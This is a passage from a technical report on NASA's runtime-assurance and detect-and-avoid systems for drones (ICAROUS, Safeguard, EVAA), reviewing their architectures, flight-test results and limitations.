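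In the other failure, the pilot turned successfully but started back toward the original course too soon, just as the other aircraft made a small correction, and Ikhana lost well clear. The same problem would arise in an automatic system when it determines how long its backup controller should keep control.

In the remaining four encounters, Ikhana descended toward an aircraft 1,000 feet below. Warnings came about 5 to 25 seconds before TCAS told the pilot to manoeuvre. Vincent and Tsakpinis attribute this wide range to poor estimates of vertical speed. They replayed the recorded data with an extra time threshold for altitude, but the threshold made almost no difference at the slow descent rate flown.

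In the eight encounters flown without manoeuvring, DAIDALUS warnings came an average of 23 seconds before the TCAS instruction, because the two systems have different thresholds. The shortest lead was six seconds, when one aircraft slowly overtook another.

NASA has since addressed some of the sensor problems. *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, describes a version that accounts for measurement uncertainty. The current software can also keep an alert active through brief changes in the data. Vincent and Tsakpinis suggest a larger altitude threshold, which could have prevented the gaps in encounters 78 and 79 but would also produce more alerts about traffic that would pass safely.

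## ICAROUS: an onboard safety architecture for small unmanned aircraft

In Flight Test 4, DAIDALUS only advised pilots on the ground, but a small drone out of its operator's sight may have to turn before anyone there can react. NASA's Langley Research Center therefore built ICAROUS (Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations of Unmanned Systems), which predicts a conflict, selects a manoeuvre and commands the autopilot to fly it, without a remote pilot. In its flight tests, ICAROUS supervised conventional mission software, mostly an autopilot following programmed waypoints, and no test used a learned controller.

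### Monitors, resolvers and a decision maker

ICAROUS runs on a companion computer, a second small computer connected to the autopilot. The autopilot stabilises the drone and flies it between waypoints. It sends the companion computer the drone's position and speed, and accepts commands in return, such as a heading to fly.

On the companion computer, separate programs exchange messages over a software bus. Each program publishes its results on the bus, and the others read the ones they need. Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues, in *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*, divide the programs by function:

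- Conflict monitors predict violations. One uses DAIDALUS for traffic, one uses PolyCARP for geofences, and a third looks for departures from the flight plan.
- Conflict resolvers compute ways to avoid a predicted violation.
- Mission applications do the drone's actual job, such as tracking a target or inspecting an object.
- A decision maker reads the monitors' warnings and calls the resolvers.

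In runtime assurance terms, the flight plan and mission applications are the primary controller, and the resolvers provide the backup. Engineers can add a monitor, for example for battery voltage, without rewriting the existing monitors. They also have to add a resolver so that the drone has a planned response to a failing battery.

### One conflict, step by step

When another aircraft approaches, the sequence is:

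1. The autopilot flies the drone toward its next waypoint. ICAROUS reads the drone's state and the traffic reports but sends no guidance.
2. The traffic monitor predicts that the drone will lose well clear within a set alerting time.
3. ICAROUS takes over guidance. The autopilot stops following its stored plan and follows commands from the companion computer, and the decision maker ignores the mission applications.
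4. DAIDALUS calculates which headings would lead to a conflict. ICAROUS selects a heading outside that range, and the autopilot turns the drone.
5. ICAROUS repeats the calculation as both aircraft move and changes the heading if necessary.
6. Once the conflict is over and the turn back would not cause a new one, ICAROUS steers the drone toward its next waypoint and the mission resumes.

The check in the last step guards against turning back too soon, as Ikhana's pilot did in Flight Test 4. It also makes ICAROUS a latched design. The sequence for a geofence is similar, but a path planner usually computes a route around the forbidden area.

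The right place to rejoin the mission depends on the job. *ICAROUS*, the original design paper by Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues, gives the example of a power-line inspection, where the drone should return to the last section it inspected because flying to the next waypoint would leave a gap in the inspection.

The original design also lets a mission designer add untrusted software, such as a complicated optimiser that nobody can verify, to select the manoeuvre in step 4. The verified resolver gives the optimiser a range of safe manoeuvres, and a verified check examines the optimiser's choice. If the optimiser finds no answer, the resolver still has a safe, though perhaps less efficient, manoeuvre available.

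### When two conflicts overlap

Each monitor describes a conflict by its severity, the time until the violation and the point of no return, which the decision maker uses to sort the conflicts.

Suppose a drone is 10 seconds from a geofence and 20 seconds from losing well clear of an aeroplane. If it can stop in two seconds, it can wait eight seconds before braking for the fence. If it needs 15 seconds to get out of the aeroplane's way, it must start turning within five. The aeroplane is therefore more urgent, even though the drone would reach the fence first. Balachandran and colleagues do not prescribe one ranking for all missions, so the designer has to choose one that suits the mission.

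A monitor can propose a "tactical" resolution, a simple manoeuvre that prevents the monitor's own conflict but does not account for others. In the example, turning away from the aeroplane might take the drone across the fence. A resolver can instead compute a "strategic" resolution, such as a path that avoids both the aeroplane and the fence. Some of the planners can treat geofences as fixed obstacles and traffic as moving ones.

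ICAROUS still switches rather than filters, but it computes a response to each situation, whereas a safety trip on the X-62A always hands control to the same backup. This flexibility makes the whole system harder to prove safe. NASA's proofs cover most of the core algorithms individually, but they do not show that the drone will always have a safe path when traffic, a geofence and a flight plan constrain it at once.

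### Flights over Langley's streets, 2017–2018

*Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, by Moore, Balachandran and colleagues, reports 123 research flights at Langley between June 2017 and March 2018. ICAROUS was on board for many of these flights, and some also carried Safeguard, a separate geofence device.

The team marked street intersections as no-fly zones and deliberately planned routes through them. In February 2018, an octocopter flew one of these routes at 8 m/s and a height of 40 metres. ICAROUS steered it around two of the zones on the way out and again on the way back.

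The team also tested ICAROUS against a hexacopter that crossed the octocopter's path. The two drones exchanged positions through short-range radios designed for cars. ICAROUS used a well-clear radius of 12 metres and a look-ahead time of 10 seconds. It turned the octocopter 90 degrees from its course, then 180 degrees, and then back to its route.

A plot from this encounter shows the octocopter violating well clear at one point in the turn, so by then ICAROUS was restoring lost separation. The drones were in no danger of colliding because the team had kept them 20 metres apart in height. Moore and colleagues wrote that ICAROUS performed as expected, but they based this on a visual inspection of the data, before a detailed analysis.

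### Encounters with a drone and a light aircraft

The ICAROUS Sense and Avoid Characterization (ISAAC) flights give better evidence, because the team repeated encounters with different settings. *Sense and Avoid Characterization of the Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations* (Consiglio, Duffy and colleagues, 2019) describes flights of an octocopter at 10 m/s near Smithfield, Virginia. The intruders approached head-on or at 90 degrees and did not react to the octocopter. The octocopter received their positions by ADS-B radio, and ICAROUS could change its heading but not its height.

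| | Unmanned intruder | Crewed intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Tempest, fixed-wing | Cirrus SR-22 |
| Speed | 20 m/s | about 51 m/s |
| Head-on closing speed | 30 m/s | about 60 m/s |
| Required separation | 1,000 or 2,000 ft | 1,000 or 2,000 ft |
| Runs | 16 | 26 |
| Losses of separation | 0 | 16 |

In the head-on runs against the Tempest, the planned paths passed 500 feet apart, but the required separation was 1,000 feet. ICAROUS had to add 500 feet and did so every time. Consiglio and colleagues suggest that the settings may have been too cautious for such slow encounters.

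The octocopter did much worse against the SR-22, with intrusions of 14 to 1,000 feet. The team attributes 15 of the 16 losses of well-clear separation to the test site and the chosen settings. The octocopter had to stay within its operators' sight, so some runs began too close to the well-clear boundary or already inside it. These losses are therefore poor evidence of how often ICAROUS would fail if runs began far enough outside the boundary.

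#### The choice of warning time

The best results against the SR-22 came with a separation of 2,000 feet and an alerting time of 20 seconds. Consiglio and colleagues conclude that this combination was effective in all tested encounters, but they flew it only five times. The team had also offset the SR-22's route by 1,000 feet, so the planned paths already provided half of the separation. At 10 m/s, the octocopter needs about 30 seconds to cover the other 1,000 feet. In a head-on encounter, the alert comes roughly 30 seconds before the aircraft pass, which leaves almost no margin.

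The team tried dividing the 20 seconds between the alerting time and the modified tau threshold and found that alerting time seemed to matter more. The formula for modified tau probably explains this. With a head-on closing speed of 60 m/s and a boundary of 2,000 feet, an alerting time of 20 seconds starts the manoeuvre at a range of about 1,810 metres. A modified tau threshold of 20 seconds, with no alerting time, starts it at about 1,460 metres, almost six seconds later.

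#### The autopilot that slowed down

The remaining loss had a different cause. The octocopter reached 10 m/s and then, for no clear reason, slowed to 0.53 m/s while the SR-22 approached at 54.5 m/s. ICAROUS began searching for a manoeuvre 21 seconds before the closest approach, when the aircraft were 1,147 metres apart. It found no safe heading because the octocopter was moving too slowly for a turn to help.

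DAIDALUS did find safe changes of speed and height, but the decision maker could not yet use them. The octocopter slowly accelerated, and ICAROUS found a usable heading five seconds later. By then it was too late to keep the required distance, and the SR-22 passed 231 metres away.

#### Comparison with simulation

Before the flights, the team ran ICAROUS in a simulator with a quadcopter model and an autopilot. They tried separations of 300 to 2,000 feet and alerting times of up to 25 seconds, and used the results to choose the flight settings.

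Consiglio and colleagues say the flights validated the simulations. The Tempest runs support this in general terms, because ICAROUS kept the required separation despite real winds, position errors and missing radio messages. But the team did not publish simulated and measured distances for the same encounters, so the simulator's accuracy is unclear. A simulation in which the autopilot works normally also cannot reveal a fault like the unexplained slowdown.

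The team counts more than 30 successful avoidance manoeuvres, although only 26 of the 42 runs kept the required separation. The higher figure may include turns that ICAROUS carried out correctly but too late.

### What ICAROUS has to trust

ICAROUS relies on the autopilot to fly both the mission and any escape maneuvers. Unlike the X-62A, the drone has no second, proven control system to fall back on. If the autopilot does not follow a command or flies too slowly, even the best heading may not help.

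The companion computer is another single point of failure. It can run the mission applications as well as the monitors, so one fault could disable both. If it stopped, the autopilot would probably continue its stored plan with nothing on board checking for conflicts. In the 2017–2018 flights, a safety pilot could intervene by remote control and had a switch to cut off commands from ICAROUS and the ground station.

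ICAROUS also needs accurate positions for the drone and nearby traffic. In the ISAAC flights, the octocopter received more than 90% of the Tempest's full-power ADS-B messages and more than 95% of the SR-22's. Even at one-hundredth of full power, 83% of the Tempest's messages arrived within the tested range of 1,200 metres. But strong vibration coincided with gaps in reception of up to ten seconds. In ten seconds, two aircraft closing at 60 m/s come 600 metres closer, about the full 2,000-foot separation.

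#### Traffic that does not broadcast

Some aircraft send no ADS-B messages, so NASA and Virginia Tech tested a small radar as another source of traffic data. In *Airborne Radar for sUAS Sense and Avoid*, Szatkowski, Kriz and colleagues first placed the radar on the ground and flew a quadcopter away from it and back. The radar tracked the departing quadcopter out to about 1,000 metres. When the quadcopter turned back, the radar took 6 to 37 seconds to establish a steady track.

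That delay could use up the whole warning time. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, the radar needs a track at about 900 metres to give an alert 20 seconds before the aircraft reaches a 1,000-foot boundary. In the first three flights, the radar regained a steady track at 574 to 859 metres. It might detect a steadily approaching drone sooner than one that has just reversed direction, and a crewed aircraft should be easier to detect. The Robot Report describes later flights near Blacksburg, Virginia, in which a multirotor carrying a radar and ICAROUS flew staged encounters.

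### Langley's onboard safety tests, 2019–2022

ICAROUS could monitor traffic and geofences. Langley's next series of tests dealt with weak batteries, failing motors and lost radio links, which can also make a drone crash. Young, Ancel and colleagues describe these tests in *Flight Testing of In-Time Safety Assurance Technologies for UAS Operations*. They cite ICAROUS as earlier work on safety monitoring but do not report using it to control the aircraft, so the tests do not add to its flight record. The new system did use the same kind of software bus.

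The 2019–2020 flights tested services such as battery prediction. Before take-off, a server estimated how much charge would remain at each waypoint, then updated the estimate every second in flight. Another program estimated the danger to people below by simulating a failure every 10 metres along the route and combining the likely impact points with population data. An onboard version of this program took about 50 milliseconds per estimate with a simple model of the fall and 500 to 700 milliseconds with a detailed one.

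For the second phase, which began in 2021, the team added software that could select a response and change the autopilot's mode. One monitor tracked the autopilot's current mode and the modes it could safely enter next. This monitor addresses part of ICAROUS's dependence on the autopilot, though Young and colleagues do not show that it would have detected the slowdown in the ISAAC flights.

The team reported in 2022 that it had completed 44 flights in this phase and that the system had generally performed as expected. The completed stages ran without the automatic response, which the team planned to engage from May 2022, so most or all of these flights tested monitoring rather than intervention.

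### Vertiport flights and present status

ICAROUS continued to fly in another NASA project, High Density Vertiplex, which used small drones as stand-ins for air taxis at busy landing sites. NASA says ICAROUS provided the autonomous detect-and-avoid function. *High Density Vertiplex Flight Test Report* (Mcswain, 2023) covers flights in spring 2022 with several drones in the air. In some runs, one drone manoeuvred to avoid another that was making an unplanned landing. Other runs tested geofence avoidance. *High Density Vertiplex* (Schaefer, Petty and colleagues, August 2024) reports on a second phase, which NASA flew in 2023.

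ICAROUS remains a research tool, which NASA has released as open source. NASA's *A Brief Introduction* calls it "a research in progress", but the page is undated and does not show how active development is. A related project, *Monitoring ICAROUS*, generates additional monitors from written requirements. There appear to be no published reports of ICAROUS flights in 2025 or 2026.

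## Safeguard: an independent geofence device

ICAROUS relies on the autopilot to carry out its manoeuvres, so it is of little use when the autopilot fails. NASA's Langley Research Center designed Safeguard for that situation. The small device detects when a drone is about to cross a geofence and can end the flight without relying on the autopilot. The autopilot is the primary controller, Safeguard is the monitor, and a mechanism that cuts the motors is the backup. The flights NASA has reported used conventional autopilots, not learned controllers.

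### Why a geofence inside the autopilot is not enough

Many commercial drones already have a geofence, but it is usually part of the autopilot's software and shares its sensors, processor and operating system. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues write in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that "if the autopilot system fails, the geofence fails". If the processor freezes, for example, both the steering and the geofence check stop.

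In August 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington, D.C.

Few drone operators could afford an autopilot built to airliner standards. *SAFEGUARD*, the first design paper (Dill, Young and Hayhurst, 2016), proposes a cheaper approach. Because nobody is on board a drone, losing one is a danger only to other aircraft and to people and property on the ground. If a reliable device keeps the drone over an empty field, an uncertified autopilot can fly it there, and a crash will cause only financial loss as long as the field stays empty.

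### An isolated device with two outputs

Before the flight, the operator loads the corners of the permitted and forbidden areas into Safeguard, along with a few numbers that describe how the drone flies. After take-off, the device needs no data from the autopilot, any other onboard system or a radio link. It has its own battery, processor, satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. Its outputs are optically isolated, so a fault elsewhere on the drone cannot send a signal back into it.

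Safeguard has two main output lines, each set to either "compliant" or "violation":

- The warning line usually goes to the autopilot or to software such as ICAROUS, which can then turn the drone or stop it.
- The terminate line goes to a separate mechanism that ends the flight. On an electric drone, this could be a cutter that severs a battery cable.

Both lines start in the "violation" state and change only after the device confirms that the drone is in a permitted position. This prevents the drone from taking off before Safeguard is ready.

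The device checks the drone's position in two ways. It computes the winding number, as PolyCARP does, and it uses ray casting, which draws a line outward from the drone and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary. An odd count means the drone is inside.

NASA developed the software to its standard for mission-critical uncrewed spacecraft. In their paper on hazard mitigation, Dill and colleagues report formal proofs of many core functions, but not of ray casting as a whole. The proofs assume exact numbers, so the team also compared the code with the formal specification at 200 points for each of 500 polygons. Wherever the two disagreed, the team checked that the point lay very close to an edge.

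The hardware's reliability was much less well established. The 2016 prototype contained several ordinary commercial parts with no reliability estimates, so the proofs are little help in estimating how often the whole device would fail.

### How far a falling drone travels

Safeguard uses three boundaries. The hard boundary is the geofence, which the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary lies a distance ε before the hard boundary, where ε is the farthest the drone could travel after the flight-ending mechanism acts. The warning boundary lies ρ × ε before the hard boundary, where ρ is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses.

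Suppose a multirotor is flying level at 15 m/s, 100 metres above the ground, when its motors stop. Without drag, it would fall for √(2 × 100 / 9.81), or about 4.5 seconds, keep its forward speed, and land about 68 metres ahead. The terminate boundary must therefore be at least 68 metres from the fence. If ρ is 1.5, for illustration, the warning comes 102 metres from the fence.

| Speed | Height | Fall time | Terminate distance | Warning distance |
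|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 100 m | 4.5 s | 68 m | 102 m |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 2.5 s | 37 m | 56 m |
| 8 m/s | 30 m | 2.5 s | 20 m | 30 m |
| 2 m/s | 30 m | 2.5 s | 5 m | 7 m |

Safeguard recalculates these distances during flight, so a slow drone can fly closer to the fence than a fast one. In the first case, a drone that does not respond to the warning reaches the terminate boundary 2.3 seconds later. At a height of 30 metres, it takes only 1.2 seconds to get there, whatever its speed, because the fall is shorter. If the drone brakes, its terminate boundary moves toward the fence, so it does not have to stop completely within that time.

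The buffers can take up much of a small site. At 15 m/s and 100 metres, the 102-metre buffer along each edge would cover all of a field 200 metres wide, leaving no room to fly.

Delay and position error add to these distances, as they did to the override height in the dive example. If the motors take half a second to stop, the drone travels another 7.5 metres.

#### Wind and gliding

A calculation that ignores drag can underestimate how far a drone travels as it falls. Drag slows the drone's forward motion, but it also slows the fall, which gives the wind more time to carry the drone. Suppose a drone is drifting toward the fence with a 10 m/s wind when it starts to fall from a height of 100 metres. Without drag, it would land 45 metres away. If drag limits its falling speed to 20 m/s, the fall takes about 6.4 seconds and the drone lands 64 metres away.

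Safeguard's calculation includes lift and drag, but in 2017 its designers were still working out how to handle wind. They considered assuming a stronger wind than forecast or forbidding take-off above a set wind speed.

Fixed-wing aircraft have another problem because they can glide without power. An aircraft that glides ten metres for each metre it descends could travel a kilometre from a height of 100 metres. In their design paper, Dill and colleagues suggest forcing the ailerons and rudder to their extreme positions to bring the aircraft down sooner. The mechanism would need its own wiring and power, since it might have to act when the autopilot has failed.

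### From cutting power to bouncing off a fence

The team first flew Safeguard on several multirotors with different autopilots. The terminate line disconnected power to the motors, and the tests included real flight terminations. Dill and colleagues call the flights successful but do not give the number of terminations or how far each drone travelled after losing power. Those distances would have tested the calculation of ε directly.

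Later tests mostly replaced the power cut with an automatic landing to avoid wrecking drones. A 2017 progress report by Young, Dill and colleagues, also titled *SAFEGUARD*, describes three kinds of flight over the streets at Langley.

In the first, Safeguard was not connected to any other system, and an octocopter repeatedly crossed the boundary of a permitted area. The device produced all of its possible signals, with no false alarms or missed detections. Young and colleagues do not describe an independent measurement of position for these flights. If they judged the signals against Safeguard's own position data, the result would show that its logic worked but could not reveal errors in that data.

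In the second, the octocopter flew at 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres toward a no-fly zone above an intersection. Safeguard's warning triggered a "bounce", in which the drone stopped and backed away. The drone then tried to continue its route and bounced twice more. It was moving more slowly on these attempts, so the warnings came closer to the zone.

In the third flight, the autopilot ignored the warning to simulate a runaway drone. The octocopter continued to the terminate boundary, where Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone reached the no-fly zone. At that speed and height, the drag-free calculation puts the terminate signal about 2.5 seconds before the drone would reach the fence.

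*Small Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Testing of Enabling Vehicle Technologies* (Glaab, Dolph and colleagues, 2018) describes Safeguard's installation on the Tempest, a fixed-wing drone. The Tempest flew at up to 25 m/s, about twice the speed of the multirotors in earlier tests. Safeguard recorded data but was not connected to the autopilot, so it could not end a flight.

NASA still cut power in some cases. Clarksville Online (2020) published NASA photographs of a test with Safeguard on board, including one of researchers examining a crashed drone. The researchers had put up a net to limit the damage.

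### The joint flights with ICAROUS

Unlike Safeguard, ICAROUS can choose a manoeuvre, but it lacks Safeguard's independence from the autopilot. NASA combined the two systems in the 2017–2018 flights at Langley. The flight log of Moore and colleagues lists both on about 74 of the 123 flights. These probably include some of the street flights that Young and colleagues describe, so the two sets of results are not fully separate evidence.

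The octocopter carried ICAROUS and Safeguard on separate hardware. A two-wire connection took Safeguard's warning and terminate signals to ICAROUS, which then commanded the autopilot. The two systems gave the drone three chances to avoid a no-fly zone:

1. ICAROUS could detect the zone itself and steer around it.
2. If Safeguard issued a warning, ICAROUS made the drone fly back along its approach path.
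3. If Safeguard issued a terminate signal, ICAROUS made the drone land before it entered the zone.

The log lists 28 flights in July 2017 for landing and bounce tests but does not give the number of each. On the final test day, in March 2018, the team deliberately placed a waypoint outside the permitted area. Safeguard's warnings caused a series of bounces before the drone abandoned that waypoint and flew to the next.

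In their preliminary look at the data, Moore and colleagues observed no false alarms or missed detections by Safeguard. They do not report when each warning or terminate signal came or how far the drone was from the fence, so it is unclear whether the signals came early or only just in time.

The wiring also removed much of the independence that Safeguard was designed to provide. Its terminate signal worked only if ICAROUS and the autopilot both acted on it. If the autopilot had frozen, the drone would have kept flying even though Safeguard had detected the danger. The joint flights therefore tested Safeguard's detection and how it worked with ICAROUS. The evidence for a cut-off that bypasses the autopilot comes from the earlier flights in which Safeguard disconnected the motors.

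### What independence costs

Safeguard's separate sensors, processor and battery add weight. The designers aimed for a device that weighed about 8 ounces (227 grams) and measured one by two by three inches. That would use 5% of the Tempest's 10-pound payload limit, but a drone weighing half a kilogram might not be able to carry it. The prototype was larger, and the team had to put it in a smaller case to fit it in the Tempest.

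Cutting the motors can also destroy the aircraft. A false terminate signal would crash a drone that was flying normally, so Safeguard has to avoid both false and missed alarms. Even after a correct signal, the drone falls on whatever is below.

A parachute would soften the impact but require a larger buffer. A drone descending from 100 metres at 5 m/s takes 20 seconds to land, and a 10 m/s wind could carry it about 200 metres in that time. A powered landing avoids both the crash and the long drift, but it needs a working flight controller.

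#### Two receivers, one set of satellites

Safeguard has its own satellite receiver, so it can keep working if the autopilot's receiver breaks. But a jammer, or a building that blocks or reflects the signals, could affect both receivers. If both placed the drone 50 metres farther from a fence than it really was, the autopilot could fly across the fence while Safeguard still reported that the drone was in a permitted area.

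Inertial sensors can fill short gaps in reception by tracking the drone's acceleration, but their errors grow quickly. An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² produces a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

The designers therefore gave Safeguard the option of a second positioning source. In tests they used Locata, which relies on small radio transmitters on the ground instead of satellites. It covers only the area around its transmitters, so someone has to install them before the flight. Even at Langley, Moore and colleagues found satellite reception patchy at low altitude along one of the streets. They had not yet finished comparing Locata's positions with those from satellites.

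The map is another possible shared cause of failure. If an operator loads the same wrong coordinates into Safeguard and the autopilot, both will use the wrong boundary. NASA applied airliner standards for navigation data to reduce this risk.

### Comparing safeguards by the assurance they buy

A designer could spend the same money on a simple cut-off or on software that chooses between several gentler responses. Neogi and colleagues propose comparing such options by their "assurance efficacy", which is how much adding a response to a particular system reduces the risk from a particular hazard.

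If a drone would otherwise escape its permitted area once in 1,000 flights, a cut-off that works 99 times out of 100 reduces that to once in 100,000. Engineers might claim once in 200,000 for more elaborate software, but only if they can show that it selects the right response in every situation.

The response software in the second phase of Langley's onboard safety tests could command a drone to hold its position, return to base or land. NASA identified more than 90,000 possible test cases for it, of which 472 were relevant failures. Removing duplicates left 92, and the team ran each of them using flight logs and a simulator. Neogi and colleagues argue that one simple, independent response to a single hazard may therefore be more effective than several responses with complicated rules for choosing among them.

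This later system also included Safeguard, whose alerts took priority because NASA had developed it to the highest assurance level of any component. An early warning made the drone hold its position until the operator decided what to do, and an urgent alert made it land. Both responses again went through the autopilot. Ancel et al. (2024) describe further flight tests of safety functions that run independently of the autopilot and can start a response automatically or through a pilot.

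Assurance efficacy cannot rank every pair of safeguards. A motor cut-off makes it less likely that a drone will leave its area, while a parachute makes an impact less severe. Neogi and colleagues treat such options as incomparable, even if they reduce the risk by the same amount. They also warn against simply adding up reductions across hazards, because the response with the larger total might leave a chance of deaths from one hazard that another response would remove.

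Designers cannot yet use the method to calculate how much assurance they gain per hour of verification. The definition measures only the reduction in risk, while the method accounts for verification effort separately, through factors such as complexity and uncertainty. Neogi and colleagues give no numerical values for Safeguard or any alternative, and they caution that risk estimates for new systems are hard to validate.

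## EVAA: choosing among several safety monitors

An aircraft with several safety monitors can receive contradictory commands from them. Mark Skoog, who led research on this problem at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California, gives an example in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). A traffic monitor commands a turn away from another aircraft and toward some rocks, while the ground monitor commands a turn toward the other aircraft to avoid the rocks. If both monitors have equal authority, the autopilot has no way to choose between them.

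Armstrong's solution is the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). Each monitor in EVAA estimates the harm that would follow if it did not get control, and an arbiter, which NASA calls the Moral Compass, gives control to the monitor with the highest estimate. The arbiter has flown on a small drone, but most of its later testing took place in simulators.

### From ground-collision avoidance to many monitors

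EVAA grew out of Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. Hook and Skoog write in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that the team finished its research for fighters in 2011, then restructured the software to fit other aircraft and began adding monitors for small drones in 2015. They also say that ASTM set up the working group behind F3269 to capture the EVAA concept.

The team used separate monitors for different hazards. Skoog told Aviation Week that a single large monitor that handled every hazard together would become as hard to certify as the AI it was supposed to supervise. He compares separate monitors to a pilot's scan, which checks the ground, then the traffic, then the next hazard.

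### The parts of EVAA

Skoog, in *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy*, gives each module a single safety function and keeps the model of the aircraft's performance separate from the rest of the software. The main parts are:

- Monitors, each for one hazard, such as terrain, other aircraft, obstacles or a geofence.
- Mission functions, such as take-off, landing, following waypoints and planning a route. These are the primary controller.
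- The coupler, which connects EVAA to a particular aircraft. A monitor requests a manoeuvre, and the coupler translates the request into commands for that aircraft's autopilot.
- The rules of behaviour, which set how much weight each kind of harm receives.
- The Moral Compass, which selects the monitor or mission function that gets control.

An integrity manager checks the software's health and the consistency of its data. Hook and Skoog also describe a second switch for use when these checks find a fault. EVAA includes a forced-landing function for emergencies, and the safety monitors can keep working while such a function flies the aircraft.

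### How the Moral Compass decides

Skoog's account in Aviation Week gives the following sequence:

1. A monitor predicts that the aircraft is about to cross a safety boundary.
2. It uses the rules of behaviour to calculate the consequence of not getting control.
3. The Moral Compass compares the consequences from all the monitors and gives control to the one with the highest.
4. That monitor's avoidance manoeuvre continues until the aircraft no longer threatens to cross the boundary. Control then goes back to the mission.

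If another monitor still needs control at the end of the manoeuvre, the same rule would presumably give it control before the mission resumed.

NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* ranks human safety above damage to property, and damage to property above completing the mission. EVAA may therefore sacrifice an unmanned aircraft to avoid one with people on board. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* labels a mid-air collision "loss of life", a collision with the ground "loss of property", and keeping a proper distance from traffic "behavioral".

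The table below shows how such a ranking could work for a drone. The scores are illustrative, not NASA's.

| Function | Harm if it does not get control | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint following | The mission fails | 1 |
| Geofence monitor | The drone breaks an airspace rule | 10 |
| Ground-collision monitor | The drone crashes | 100 |
| Air-collision monitor | People in another aircraft may die | 1,000 |

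NASA's three-part ranking leaves out airspace rules. The table puts them above the mission because a geofence monitor must be able to override waypoint following.

#### Where likelihood enters

It is less clear how EVAA accounts for the probability of each harm. Suppose a drone has a 95% chance of hitting a hillside and a 5% chance of hitting a crewed aircraft. If the arbiter uses only severity, it gives control to the air-collision monitor (1,000 versus 100). If it multiplies severity by probability, it gives control to the ground-collision monitor (95 versus 50).

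In his interview, Skoog describes the choice as based only on consequences. But his slides call the method "risk-based", and a later NASA article says that the Moral Compass weighs "the odds of safety". None of these accounts gives a formula.

Likelihood does affect when a monitor requests control. The ground-collision monitor predicts several escape paths and acts when the last usable one is about to meet terrain or an obstacle. By then a collision is very likely unless the aircraft manoeuvres. This EVAA monitor therefore requests control only when the aircraft is close to the point of no return, which ICAROUS uses to rank conflicts.

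### The 2017 flights: a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle

NASA began flying the first version of EVAA on a small unmanned aircraft in May 2017, after tests with the flight hardware connected to a simulator. One aim was to see how several monitors would interact if the team coordinated them only by choosing which one had control. The primary controller was conventional software that followed waypoints.

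In one flight, the drone had to avoid both a no-fly zone and a 600-foot-tall obstacle. Skoog's figure of the flight marks where waypoint following, the geofence monitor and the ground-collision monitor each had control. Most likely, the planned route led toward the no-fly zone, the geofence monitor turned the drone away, and the new path led toward the obstacle. The ground-collision monitor then took over because preventing a crash had priority over staying out of the zone.

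The drone might have to break one limit to respect another. For example, at 45 knots and 30 degrees of bank, its turn radius is about 95 metres, so a 90-degree turn away from an obstacle carries it about 95 metres sideways. If the no-fly zone starts 50 metres to that side and the other side is blocked, the turn takes the drone about 45 metres into the zone, but under NASA's ranking it should still make the turn.

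Once the drone has cleared the obstacle, the ground-collision monitor releases control and the geofence monitor tries to steer the drone out of the zone. If the shortest way out leads back toward the obstacle, the ground-collision monitor has to intervene again. The drone could keep going back and forth even with both monitors working correctly.

The second version of EVAA has features that might prevent this. Skoog's diagram includes a list of "non-viable maneuvers by consequence", which suggests that a monitor could warn the others about turns that would cause a collision. The geofence monitor could then choose a longer but clear way out. The integrity checks also cover how long a monitor keeps control and whether the mission is making progress, so they might detect a stuck drone.

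The 2017 flight shows that EVAA could pass control between monitors on a real aircraft. Skoog does not report how close the drone came to the obstacle, whether it entered the no-fly zone or how many times the team repeated the test, so the flight is not evidence of how reliably the method works.

### Simulators in place of the HQ-90

NASA planned to test the second version in a project called Resilient Autonomy, with the FAA and the US Department of Defense. Norris and Warwick's *NASA Tests ‘Moral Compass’ For Autonomous Aircraft* describes plans to fly it on two HQ-90s, drones of about 120 pounds that take off vertically and then fly on wings.

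The team planned to give EVAA more authority in four stages:

1. EVAA would receive sensor data but have no control.
2. A pilot or ground operator would press a switch to start one of its avoidance manoeuvres.
3. The ground-collision and air-collision monitors would start manoeuvres themselves.
4. The team would add the remaining monitors, including the geofence and forced landing.

California's stay-at-home order stopped flight testing while the team was preparing for the second stage of flights, so the team switched to simulators that its members could run from home. In one demonstration, the software lead served as the primary controller, flying a simulated aircraft with a joystick, and EVAA, running on flight hardware, interrupted him when it detected a danger.

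The HQ-90 flights do not appear to have taken place. They had not yet happened in May 2021, when Aviation Week's Guy Norris hoped to see them later that year. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) describes a move from flight tests to distributed simulators, and NASA's later article says that the pandemic "kept the team from completing flight tests". That wording could allow for a few early flights, but there seem to be no published reports of EVAA controlling an HQ-90.

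The project flew another drone, an Alta 8, in March 2021. NASA says these flights collected data with a navigation module from its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but does not mention EVAA. *Supervised Autonomous Function Executive*, a presentation by MTSI, a contractor that worked on EVAA, says EVAA has flown on several aircraft since 2010. That probably includes flights of the earlier ground-collision systems, because the team completed the first EVAA design only in February 2017.

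NASA reports that in simulation, EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small drones, and that its forced-landing function was at least as safe as a human pilot who could see the aircraft in rural and wilderness areas. NASA's article gives no figures for either result. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* adds that EVAA resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards, which is more relevant to the Moral Compass.

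Testing only in simulation was a limitation because the monitors rely on models of how much space each manoeuvre needs. The team had planned to build those models from the second stage of tests, in which an operator would start the manoeuvres. Without flights, it could measure only how a simulated aircraft turned and climbed.

### Two automated helicopters, 2022–2023

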